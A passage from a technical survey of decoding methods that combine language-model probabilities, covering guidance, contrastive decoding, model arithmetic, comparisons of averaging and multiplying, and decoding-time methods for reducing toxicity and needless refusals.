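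Suppose a system prompt asks for sad replies. The first token "Unfortunately" has a probability of 0.20 with the system prompt and 0.02 without it, while "The" has 0.40 with it and 0.50 without. In ordinary generation, "The" is twice as likely as "Unfortunately". At γ = 1.5, "Unfortunately" is 1.8 times as likely as "The", and at γ = 3 it is 78 times as likely.

### The first large test

In 2023, Sanchez and colleagues ran the first large test of guidance for text, on models that are now far behind the best. They compared γ = 1 with γ = 1.5 for fifteen models on nine benchmarks with short answers. Most scores rose. Meta's LLaMA 7B, for example, correctly predicted the last word of 81.3% of passages, up from 73.6%. But all fifteen models scored lower on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and every LLaMA model scored lower on trivia and yes/no questions. The researchers could not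 explain all of the exceptions.

Guidance runs a model twice, which takes about as much computation as running a model twice the size once. The two approaches showed no statistically significant difference on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance was better on two of the others, and the larger model was better on the remaining two.

They also tested whether guidance makes a chatbot follow its system prompt. The second run used the chatbot's default system prompt instead of no prompt, so guidance amplified only what the new instruction changed, such as a request for a sad reply. People compared guided and ordinary replies in 611 blind votes. At γ = 3, they judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better 75% of the time, and that the replies were equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell at γ = 4 and above.

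### Later tests with system prompts

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic test from 14 system prompts that people had written for real chatbots. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or conflicts with it. In another 504, the conversation contains up to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, which may distract the model from its instructions. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its grades matched the researchers' 94% of the time. The researchers also added two existing kinds of test: a game in which attackers try to get past an access code, and a set of formatting rules placed in the system prompt.

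The table shows the percentage of cases passed by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and by a version that Mu and colleagues had trained further to follow system prompts:

| Test | Original, γ = 1 | Original, γ = 1.5 | Original, γ = 2 | Retrained, γ = 1 | Retrained, γ = 1.5 | Retrained, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten cases | 51.9 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
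| Access-code game | 55.4 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 78.8 | 79.2 |
| Formatting rules | 66.6 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model with distracting examples and formatting rules. The gains on the handwritten cases were within the margin of error. On another benchmark of simple rules and games, guidance changed both models' scores by less than two points. Further training helped more than guidance on every test in the table, and guidance added little after that training.

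In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, again using a default system prompt for the second run. At γ = 2, all five followed formatting rules better, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 8.5 points, the same as in Mu and colleagues' formatting test, but the other four gained only 1.1 to 2.5. Guidance may therefore help other models less than Mu and colleagues' results for the original Llama model suggest. At γ = 3, four of the five did worse than without guidance.

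Stronger guidance was more useful when the instruction went against the model's training. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model told to play a student who is bad at maths still solved 91% of the problems. Its score fell to 31.5% at γ = 2 and 11% at γ = 3. However, its score when playing a *good* student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at γ = 3, so some of the bad student's drop was probably a general loss of ability.

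In another test, Dong and colleagues told models to answer questions on one subject and refuse all others. Their figures show that all five models answered permitted questions less often, although they describe this rate as stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 99% to 44% at γ = 3.

According to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), developers have not widely adopted guidance for running large language models. Two possible reasons are that it requires a second run for every token and that it improves well-trained models only slightly.

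### Contrastive decoding

The distribution to move away from can also come from a weaker model. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so the subtraction should penalise text with these faults. One set of experiments used Meta's OPT with 13 billion parameters as the large model and OPT with 125 million as the small one.

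The score of a token is

log p_strong(token) − log p_weak(token)

which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The weights are 1 and −1, so they sum to zero, whereas the weights in guidance sum to one. Guidance multiplies a token's own probability by a power of the ratio. Contrastive decoding keeps only the ratio, which is also what decides the ranking under guidance when γ is extremely large.

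A ratio can be huge even when both probabilities are tiny. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.0001 in the strong model and 0.0000001 in the weak one. Its ratio is 1,000, so by ratio it ranks far above a sensible token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, whose ratio is 2. At γ = 2, guidance with the same two models would still make the sensible token 12 times as likely as the rare one, but the rare token would become more likely above a γ of about 2.4.

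Li and colleagues found such a case in a sentence about where and when someone was born. The highest-scoring next token was "NetMessage", which had a probability of three in a billion under the strong model and about 37,500 times less under the weak model. The correct token, "1961", scored much lower, although its probability under the strong model was 0.1.

The ratio also undervalues correct tokens that both models predict with near certainty. OPT splits the word "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many wrong continuations score higher.

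Li and colleagues fix both problems with a *plausibility cut*. They keep only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's, and rank these by the ratio. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, the cut is at 0.06, which removes the token at 0.0001. After "unic", the cut is at about 0.099 and only "orn" remains, so the weak model has no influence.

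With the cut, the rule is no longer a pure product. A product scores each token using only the models' probabilities for that token, but whether a token survives the cut also depends on the probability of the most likely token. Mu and colleagues found that the same cut modestly improved results in their guidance tests, though they acknowledge that it departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance. The cut is essential for contrastive decoding. Without it, the text became gibberish, and a score for similarity to human writing fell from 0.92 to 0.01, where 1 is best.

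The table compares three methods for OPT-13B on Wikipedia articles. Nucleus sampling, a standard method, draws each token from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. Non-repetition measures how rarely a text repeats short sequences of words, and coherence measures how close its meaning stays to the prompt.

| Method | Non-repetition | Similarity to human text | Coherence |
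|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Contrastive decoding | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Across all the models and types of text, human judges preferred contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency.

Low repetition within a text doesn't mean that continuations of the same prompt will vary. Li and colleagues search for the continuation with the highest total score, so a given prompt always produces the same one. When they sampled from the scores instead, the text was more repetitive and less like human writing.

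The method also depends on a weak model that has the same faults as the strong model, but more severely. A crude model that uses only the last two words makes different mistakes, and using it lowered quality. For summarisation, where a small trained model's most likely outputs are already good, subtracting that model gave worse summaries than using no weak model.

### Language model arithmetic

Guidance and contrastive decoding are both weighted sums of log-probabilities. In *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) extend such sums to any number of models, prompts and classifiers. To get a childlike fairy tale, for example, they take the log-probabilities of a model prompted to write for children and subtract 0.6 times those of the same model prompted to write for adults.

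They justify these formulas with the KL problem that earlier led to the product, but allow weights λᵢ that can be negative and need not sum to one. If Λ is the sum of the weights, the quantity to minimise is

Σᵢ λᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ) = Λ × [KL(q‖product) − log Z]

where the product gives each pᵢ the exponent λᵢ/Λ. If Λ is positive, the product is the best q. In the fairy-tale example, Λ is 0.4, so the exponents are 2.5 and −1.5. A subtraction of 0.6 looks mild, but it is equivalent to guidance at γ = 2.5.

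If Λ is zero, as in contrastive decoding, the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. The terms that reward a spread-out distribution cancel, so the best q puts all its probability on the token with the highest ratio. This is why contrastive decoding is more naturally used to search for the best text than to define a distribution to sample from.

In a product, one model can nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore add a *union* operator, which takes the larger of the two probabilities and rescales. This is the maximum rule from the earlier family of generalised means. Before rescaling, a token with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.00001 gets 0.3, compared with about 0.002 in an equally weighted product. They derive the rule from a KL optimisation problem in which each token is compared only with the model that gives it the higher probability.

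The union is close to an equally weighted average. The larger of two probabilities is between one and two times their mean, so after rescaling, each token's probability is within a factor of two of the average. In one example, Dekoninck and colleagues combined a prompt to answer as a human with a prompt to answer as an alien. The product sounded mostly human, while the union produced a character who claimed to be human but kept mentioning a home on another world.

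The union can also make subtraction more selective if the developer subtracts the union of the unwanted style and the original model, rather than the style alone. Tokens that are no more likely in that style than in the original model then keep their original relative probabilities. At a weight of 0.96, a token that is 10% more likely in the unwanted style becomes about ten times less likely, and the probability of one that is twice as likely falls almost to zero.

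This selectivity preserved fluency in experiments that steered models away from toxic text. Fluency was measured by *perplexity*, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. Plain subtraction with a weight of 0.6 raised the perplexity of text from Pythia-12B from 22.9 to 32.4. The union version with a weight of 0.96 left perplexity at 22.9 and reduced toxicity slightly more than plain subtraction did. At 0.99, the union version also reduced fluency, raising perplexity to 26.2.

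### What strong weights do to text

Guidance usually makes the next-token distribution narrower. Sanchez and colleagues found that it lowered the mean entropy from 5.4 to 4.7 across about 33,000 prompts. It also changed the order of the most likely tokens, which lowering the temperature would not do.

The loss of variety appeared in programming tests, which count a problem as solved if any of several attempts works. For a model with 350 million parameters, a little guidance improved the first attempt but reduced the number of problems solved in 100 attempts:

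| γ | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Without guidance, the model occasionally solved some hard problems that it never solved with guidance. In separate tests on maths problems, guidance made models more likely to finish their reasoning with an answer in the right format, but large guidance weights made the reasoning worse.

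Fluency can improve with a little guidance before declining as guidance increases. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) measured perplexity for a diffusion language model on seven tasks, such as writing with a given sentiment or length. On every task, perplexity was lowest at a guidance weight of 0.5, where zero means no guidance. It rose beyond a weight of about 1, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times its minimum. On most tasks, the model also followed the instruction less often at high weights, mainly because it overshot the target.

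Low perplexity alone doesn't show that a text is good. Li and colleagues found that repetitive text had an average log-probability of −0.79 per token, against −3.20 for human text, so a model stuck in a loop can look very fluent by this measure. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) names both repetition and loss of fluency as problems for diffusion language models under strong conditioning.

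### Choosing or varying the weight

The best weight γ depends on how much text the model writes. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models that run the same layers several times before producing each token. It uses the prediction after the first pass as the weak model and the final prediction as the strong one. The best γ was about 1.5 for multiple-choice questions. When the models wrote their answers, the best range was 1.2 to 1.3, and performance fell steeply above 1.3 because each altered token affects everything that follows. Values of γ below 1, which mix in some of the weak prediction, made results worse on both kinds of task.

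Liu and colleagues also separated the adjustment into a part that only sharpens the distribution and a part that changes the ranking of the tokens. On a test of choosing the best ending for a passage, the reranking part alone raised one model's accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the full adjustment, so including the sharpening was slightly harmful there.

Reordering matters most when the model is undecided. On science questions, guidance at γ = 1.5 added between 6 and 13 points on the fifth of questions where the models were least confident, and almost nothing where they were most confident. Liu and colleagues therefore vary the weight at each token:

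γ − 1 = (maximum strength) × [1 − (p₁ − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest next-token probabilities. If these are 0.95 and 0.02, the rule uses 7% of the maximum strength, and if they are 0.40 and 0.38, it uses 98%. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a 2.6-billion-parameter model solved 61.9% on the first attempt without guidance, 70.6% with a fixed weight and 73.3% with the varying weight. On the 2025 problems, the fixed weight did slightly better than the varying one. Both also raised the share of problems solved within ten attempts, so the contrast did not cause the loss of variety seen in the earlier programming tests.

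*Less is More* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and applies guidance only to uncertain tokens, where the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a threshold. The second run adds "OUTPUT ERROR" to the text so far, so that guidance moves away from what the model would write after an error. For Qwen3-32B, applying guidance at γ = 1.5 to every token lowered the average score on general, science and programming tests from 88.7 to 86.0. Applying it to only 13% of tokens raised the score to 89.7.

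To check the explanation, Yang and colleagues also applied guidance to only the confident tokens. On the 2024 competition problems, Qwen3-8B scored 73.8% without guidance, 71.7% with guidance on confident tokens and 78.3% with guidance on uncertain ones. The competition has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, even over eight runs. Some of the largest gains elsewhere came from a smaller model that had been repeating itself because it always chose the most likely token. Ordinary random sampling might have fixed part of that problem with less computation.

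*SPREG* (2026) likewise criticises a fixed weight and uses uncertainty to decide when to intervene. *SyRuP* (2026) helps models follow system prompts. It considers only the model's most likely tokens and combines the contrast with a learned reward for obeying the instruction. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* uses reinforcement learning to find a schedule for the guidance weight in diffusion language models. When the text had to include certain keywords or be a certain length, the learned weight rose and then fell during generation. For sentiment, it fell steadily from the start.

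## Direct comparisons of averaging and multiplying

Most of the guidance experiments compare multiplication with an unmodified model, so they don't show whether averaging would have done as well. In direct comparisons, which apply both rules to the same models and tasks, multiplying does better when the combined model's answer is sampled at random, and the two rules perform nearly equally well when the model always writes the most likely token.

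### Accuracy of sampled answers

Chan and colleagues tested four rules from the family of generalised means: the minimum, the product, the average and the maximum. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. In each test they combined, with equal weights, either one model with two prompts or two models with the same prompt. The five tasks were sorting words alphabetically, writing database queries, writing JSON that fits a given format, solving school maths problems and answering multiple-choice questions.

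The researchers approximated each whole-answer combination by sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles, using 100 questions per task and five random seeds. They measured expected accuracy, the chance that a single answer sampled from the combination is correct. The table gives the results in percent for one model with two prompts. Each cell lists Llama, Qwen and Phi in that order.

| Task | Weaker prompt | Better prompt | Average | Product | Minimum |
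|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.9 / 4.5 / 25.7 | 37.1 / 13.6 / 26.2 | 37.5 / 9.6 / 27.3 | 41.2 / 15.8 / 28.5 | 43.2 / 16.0 / 29.0 |
| Database queries | 36.8 / 50.2 / 30.9 | 36.9 / 54.5 / 36.4 | 39.3 / 52.4 / 33.6 | 41.9 / 56.2 / 35.7 | 42.4 / 56.4 / 35.8 |
| JSON | 83.3 / 94.3 / 82.3 | 86.1 / 95.9 / 87.8 | 86.9 / 95.5 / 86.1 | 88.9 / 95.5 / 87.1 | 89.7 / 95.6 / 88.3 |
| School maths | 72.1 / 66.8 / 5.3 | 73.6 / 84.8 / 15.4 | 73.4 / 75.0 / 3.9 | 78.1 / 77.2 / 33.1 | 76.5 / 79.1 / 28.4 |
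| Multiple choice | 45.5 / 71.9 / 73.5 | 58.3 / 73.3 / 77.2 | 49.7 / 71.9 / 74.2 | 54.5 / 72.8 / 75.3 | 57.2 / 72.8 / 75.2 |

The product beat the average in 14 of the 15 cases and tied in the other, with a median lead of 2.2 percentage points. The minimum did better than the product in 11 cases, usually by less than a point. The maximum never beat the average.

Beating the better of the two prompts was harder. The product did so in eight cases and the minimum in nine. All eight of the product's gains were large compared with the variation between seeds, but 100 questions is a small sample, and a different set could change the size of the gains. On the multiple-choice questions, no rule beat the better prompt for any model, but the product still did at least as well as the average.

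Chan and colleagues report similar gains from combining two different models. They also ran UniTE and GaC, two published methods that average token probabilities across models with different vocabularies. Both scored below the two models' mean accuracy. The comparison was hard for these methods because the paired models differed a lot in accuracy, and earlier work had found the methods weak in such cases.

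### Why the average could not win this test

As with risk, the expected accuracy of an exact average is the weighted mean of its members' accuracies, so it can't exceed the better member's. The table's figures for the average differ from these means because ten particles only approximate the exact average. On database queries, Llama's average scored 39.3%, although both prompts scored about 37%. On school maths, Phi's average scored 3.9%, although the mean accuracy of its two prompts is 10.4%.

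Picking one of the two prompts at random for each question gives the exact mean. Compared with those means, the product scored higher in 14 cases and tied in one, with a median lead of 2.6 points. Its largest lead, for Phi on school maths, was 23 points in this comparison, down from 29.

The product does better than the average when the members agree on the right answer but make different mistakes. Suppose one prompt gives the right answer a probability of 0.50, one wrong answer 0.49 and another wrong answer 0.01, and the second prompt swaps the two wrong answers. The average is right 50% of the time, and the product 78%. The product has no comparable advantage on a question that one prompt almost always gets right and the other almost always gets wrong.

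Chan and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where the gains came mainly from questions on which both prompts succeeded some of the time. Llama had many such questions. Qwen, which gained less, had fewer, because often both of its prompts succeeded, both failed, or only one succeeded. The two multiple-choice prompts differed only in capitalisation, punctuation and separators, so their mistakes may have overlapped too much for any combination to help.

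Adding a third or later prompt to the minimum raised accuracy further for Llama and Phi but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and database queries. For the product and the minimum, runs that more closely approximated the exact whole-answer combination were usually more accurate, but for the average and the maximum the relationship was weak and mostly negative. On word sorting with Phi, multiplying token by token scored 26.2%, the same as the better prompt alone, while the whole-answer product scored 28.5%. Developers who multiply next-token probabilities, as most do, may therefore see smaller gains than those in the table.

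These tests cover models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. They don't include models trained for long reasoning, frontier models, or open-ended tasks such as creative writing or conversation.

### Choosing the most likely answer

The limit on the average applies only to sampled answers. If the developer picks the average's most likely answer instead of sampling, the average can beat both of its members.

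Suppose one member assigns probability 0.45 to the right answer, 0.54 to one wrong answer and 0.01 to another, and the other member again swaps the probabilities of the two wrong answers. Each member's most likely answer is wrong. Their average assigns 0.45 to the right answer and 0.275 to each wrong one, so its most likely answer is right. A single sample from the average is right only 45% of the time, but voting, which keeps the most common answer among many samples, will usually pick the right one. Of 100 samples, about 45 will be right and about 27 or 28 will match each wrong answer.

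With two possible answers, the equally weighted average and product always favour the same one, but with three they can favour different ones. If one member gives answers A, B and C probabilities of (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) and the other gives them (0.01, 0.35, 0.64), the average favours A and the product favours B, the only answer with a reasonably high probability under both members.

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* compares averaging and multiplying in this setting. The combined model writes the most probable token at every step. Each model in the product has an exponent of one, but exponents of one half would produce the same text because they rank the tokens in the same order. The two pairs tested were Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) with OLMo 2 (1 billion), and Qwen2.5 (3 billion) with Falcon 3 (7 billion).

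| Pair | Test | The two members | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | School maths | 34.3, 33.5 | 38.1 | 39.3 |
| Small | Harder maths | 13.1, 5.9 | 10.1 | 9.7 |
| Small | Planning | 27.7, 21.9 | 26.6 | 26.1 |
| Small | Multiple choice | 15.2, 13.0 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| Large | School maths | 71.3, 76.7 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| Large | Harder maths | 27.9, 26.1 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| Large | Planning | 36.7, 36.3 | 36.7 | 34.7 |
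| Large | Multiple choice | 37.7, 42.7 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

The average clearly beat both members of each pair on school maths, and both members of the large pair on the harder maths. It beat the product in six of the eight rows. In a second version of the experiment, which combined the same models one byte at a time, the product was ahead in five of eight. The two rules never differed by more than 2.5 points in either version. The planning and harder maths tests had 700 questions each, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

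The paper argues that products suit next-token prediction better than averages do. A token chosen from an average may be likely under one model and unlikely under the other, so the second model then has to continue text it was unlikely to generate. This is a plausible drawback of averaging token by token, but these results show no consistent sign of it.

Part of the product's lead on sampled answers in Chan and colleagues' tests may also come from sharpening alone, since a product concentrates probability when its members disagree. Concentrating a single model's probability on its preferred tokens raised accuracy by more than 25 points without any second source of knowledge. Falcon 3 alone solved 76.7% of the school maths problems when it always wrote its most likely token, but only 47.5% when it sampled tokens at random. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 71.3% and 45.7%, respectively.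 Comparing the product with the better prompt at a lower temperature would separate the effect of sharpening from that of combining knowledge.

### When a product fails for a technical reason

The experiments in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction* also show that an accidental veto can badly reduce a product's accuracy. Qwen's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and Falcon's about 131,000, but they share only about 64,000. A simple way to combine such models is to give a token zero probability under any model that lacks it, but the product then gives zero probability to every token that either model lacks. The product of the large pair solved 27.6% of the school maths problems and 1.9% of the multiple-choice questions. The average solved 80.7% and 42.7%, about the same as with the more careful method.

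Suppose one model writes "sunflower" as a single token and the other writes it as "sun" followed by "flower". The second model gives the single token zero probability, so their product is also zero, even though both models would have written the same word. The average keeps half of the first model's probability. The method used for the table avoids this problem by converting each model to the shared vocabulary. It gives each shared token roughly the total probability of all the model's own tokens that begin with it.

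Averaging did not solve every vocabulary problem. On the planning test, averaging and multiplying both scored about 26% with the simple method, about ten points below either member alone.

### How one strong member changes the result

Accuracy ignores how much probability a model gives to the right answer. *Log loss* measures this directly. It is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so lower is better. Balsubramani proves an identity that gives the product's log loss exactly:

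loss(product) = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + log Z

He checked the underlying mathematics numerically on next-token distributions from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Since log Z is never positive, the product's loss is never higher than the weighted mean of its members' losses. With two equally weighted members, the product beats the better one only if −log Z is larger than half the difference between their losses. The more the members differ in quality, the more their predictions must disagree for the product to beat the better one.

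The average has a different guarantee, which the product lacks. With equal weights, the average's log loss is at most log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the better member's.

It does not follow that averaging is always better when one member is strong. Suppose a strong member gives three possible tokens probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and the first is correct. The result then depends on whether the weak member is merely unsure or confidently wrong:

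| Weak member | Average's probability for the correct token | Product's probability for the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure: (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Confidently wrong: (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.46 | 0.28 |

An unsure member gives the tokens similar probabilities, so it has little effect on their relative odds in the product. A confidently wrong member gives the correct token a probability near zero, which nearly rules it out. In both cases the strong member alone would have done better, and a developer who knows which member is stronger can give it more weight. The normaliser can't be used to identify the stronger member, because it measures only how much the members disagree.

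### Probability forecasts

When the output is a probability, such as a monitor's estimate that an answer is faulty, its accuracy matters as much as the decision based on it. Tammet and colleagues measured how much log loss increases when a developer combines two such estimates with the wrong formula. Their forecasters were simulations, not language models, so the correct probability was known in every case. The table shows each rule's extra log loss relative to that correct probability, in bits per forecast.

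| Relation between the two estimates | Average | Product, exponents of one half | Product, exponents of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| They describe alternative cases, and only one applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| They rest on independent evidence | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| They rest on independent evidence, but both are overconfident | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

In the last row, each forecaster reported twice the log-odds that its evidence justified. Exponents of one half correct this exactly, because they halve the reported log-odds before adding them. Exponents of one gave the worst result in that row, although they were perfect when the forecasters reported the same evidence accurately.

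Shared errors affect the rules differently. In the earlier example of two monitors that each report 0.8, multiplying with exponents of one gives 0.94, while the other two rules give 0.8. If the monitors share their evidence, 0.94 counts it twice and loses about 0.17 bits. That is more than the loss of about 0.12 bits from answering 0.8 when their evidence is independent, which fails to count all of it.

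A common exponent cannot fully correct for partly shared evidence. In one simulation, two forecasters each saw one shared observation and one private one. The best common exponent was 0.6, but it still left a loss of 0.044 bits because the right correction varied from case to case. Forecasters with different faults need different exponents. When one forecaster doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, exponents of one half and two, respectively, recovered the correct answer, which no common exponent could do.

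These differences change decisions mainly when the two kinds of mistake have unequal costs. Tammet and colleagues considered a system that can send a possibly faulty answer to a human reviewer. If a review costs half as much as releasing a faulty answer, all three formulas in the table lead to the same decisions. If it costs a fifth as much, the wrong formula can raise the avoidable cost. With independent evidence, for example, it rose from 0.165 to 0.182, on a scale where releasing one faulty answer costs 1.

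Real language models may be closer to the shared-evidence case than to the independent one. In the experiments by Zou and Liu described earlier, the errors of two companies' models had correlations above 0.9. Correlations this high favour an average, or exponents that sum to one, unless a developer has checked that the estimates are independent.

### Which conditions favour which rule

A product can beat both its members more easily when they are of similar quality. In six of Chan and colleagues' 15 cases, the two prompts scored within two points of each other. The product beat the better prompt in four of these and trailed it by at most half a point in the other two. Where the prompts were further apart, the product beat the better one in four of nine cases, and its worst result was a loss of 7.6 points for Qwen on school maths. Unequal members were a problem for averaging too. On the harder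 maths test, the small pair scored 13.1% and 5.9%, and both averaging and multiplying did worse than the stronger member.

Averaging and multiplying both benefit when the members' mistakes are independent. Multiplying then improves sampled answers, while averaging helps only when the developer picks the most likely answer or takes a vote. Neither rule can remove a mistake that all the members share.

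Whether averaging or multiplying does better can depend on the score used. The product does better on expected accuracy, neither rule clearly wins on accuracy of the most likely token, and either can win on log loss, depending on how the members' errors are related. None of these studies measured variety, where the average should do better in theory.

None of these comparisons measured harm either, and their accuracy results do not carry over to it, because a product strengthens any answer its members share, including harmful ones. An average also stays between its best and worst members, which limits its expected accuracy but is useful for safety.

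## Experiments on making language models safer

Other experiments do measure harm, but they rarely compare averaging with multiplying. Most apply one rule, usually with weights large enough to extrapolate, and compare the result with an unmodified model or with unrelated defences. They still show how much each rule reduces harm, and how much it lowers quality and increases refusals of harmless requests. The same rules can also make a model less safe.

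### Multiplying by the ratio of two models

An early method came from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*. It uses a base model and two smaller or equal-sized helpers, one fine-tuned on clean text and the other on toxic text. The probability of the next token is proportional to

p(token) × [p_clean(token) / p_toxic(token)]^α

DExperts sets α to 2, so the three exponents are 1, 2 and −2, which sum to one. As contrastive decoding showed, a ratio of probabilities can favour a token that is very unlikely under every model. DExperts prevents this by first discarding all tokens outside the top 90% of the base model's probability mass.

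The base model was GPT-2 Large. The clean helper was trained on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the toxic helper on about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts, and Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the continuations for toxicity. In the table, lower perplexity means more fluent text, and variety is the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

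| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation among the 25 | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Clean helper alone | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| DExperts with only the toxic helper | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts with both helpers | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The clean helper alone was barely safer than GPT-2, so choosing between them at random for each continuation could not have brought the first figure below 46.4%. The ratio works better because both helpers were trained on the same kind of comments. Dividing one helper's probabilities by the other's cancels much of what they share, such as the style of an online comment, and leaves mainly the difference in toxicity.

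The version with only the toxic helper lacks this advantage because it uses the base model in place of the clean helper. This gives the base model a weight of 3 and the toxic helper a weight of −2, the same weights as in guidance at γ = 3. The text is pushed away from everything that distinguishes toxic comments from ordinary web text, and both fluency and variety fell.

Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. They judged the DExperts continuation less toxic only 10% more often than they judged GPT-2's less toxic, and they rated the two equally fluent. The comparison used single continuations of harmless prompts, and many such continuations are harmless under either model.

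The helpers can be small and take little computation to train. With helpers based on the smallest GPT-2, the toxic share was 11.8%, although perplexity rose to 38.2. Training on about 650 toxic comments and a matching amount of clean text was enough to equal the best earlier method. The same helpers cut the toxic share of GPT-3 Ada from 51.5% to 11.1%, although that model was available only through an online service that revealed its 100 most likely tokens. The main computational burden during generation is that three models must process every token. GPT-2 continues text instead of answering requests, so the study could not measure refusals.

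### Subtracting an uncensored model

Chat models can be tested for helpfulness as well as harm. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an uncensored version of the same model, prompted to behave badly. At every token, the researchers subtracted α times the uncensored model's logits from the ordinary model's. They measured safety on BeaverTails, a set of safety-related prompts, using a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers. For quality, they used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one of its own, and the score is the percentage of comparisons that the tested answer won.

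As α rose from 0 to 1, harmful answers fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but the quality score on requests the model had already answered safely fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Hu and colleagues conclude that contrast should not apply to every token of every answer.

Their formula explains much of the collapse, because its exponents, 1 and −α, sum to 1 − α instead of one. At α = 0.5, the result equals guidance at γ = 2 with the temperature doubled, and at α = 0.75, it equals guidance at γ = 4 with the temperature quadrupled. At α = 1, only the ratio of the two models' probabilities remains. Hu and colleagues also cut unlikely tokens only after the subtraction, which may be too late to prevent the gibberish that Li and colleagues saw without a plausibility cut. The pilot therefore shows the danger of an unprotected ratio, and a product whose weights sum to one may degrade the text much less. Some of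 the measured drop in harm may not be real, because the classifier does not count unreadable answers as harmful.

Hu and colleagues then used the same contrast more selectively. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks them. If the guard flags a problem, the system deletes those tokens and generates new ones with the contrast, up to five times. These are the results:

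| α | Harmful answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new tokens without contrast) | 10.1% | 58.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 57.7 |
| 0.75 | 7.3% | 54.5 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 49.6 |

Even at α = 1, the answers kept most of their quality, because the contrast was not applied to answers that passed the check. The harm figures are probably too favourable, because the same classifier served as the guard and later judged the answers, so any harmful text it failed to recognise passed the check and was not counted. Users also had to wait for an average of 58 tokens per answer.

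Self-criticism, which involves no arithmetic on probabilities, did slightly better. When the guard flagged a problem, the model wrote a short criticism of its own answer and continued from there. With this method, 4.5% of answers were harmful and the quality score was 56.0. The study did not report refusals of harmless requests separately.

### Contrast that reduces needless refusals

Subtraction does not always make a model more cautious. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images. The safety of a request can depend on the image, as with a question about practising a golf swing in a crowded office. Replacing the images with blank ones hardly changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety decisions, which suggests the model was reacting mainly to the words.

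SafeCoDe starts by running the model twice, once with the real image and once with a version blurred by random noise. It subtracts a multiple of the second set of logits from the first, which lowers the probability of whatever the model would have written without a clear view of the image. If an alarming word triggers a refusal regardless of the picture, the subtraction makes that refusal less likely.

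On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that may look risky, this step alone reduced refusals from 5.0% to 3.8%. Refusals fell for two of the three kinds of request but rose from 4% to 5% for requests that mention a harm in order to deny it. On MSSBench, which pairs the same question with safe and unsafe images, the share of unsafe cases that the model handled correctly rose from 7.3% to 9.5% in ordinary conversations, and from 14.5% to 29.1% when the model acted as an assistant in a physical setting. Contrast thus reduced both refusals of harmless requests overall and missed dangers, although the model still missed most of the dangers.

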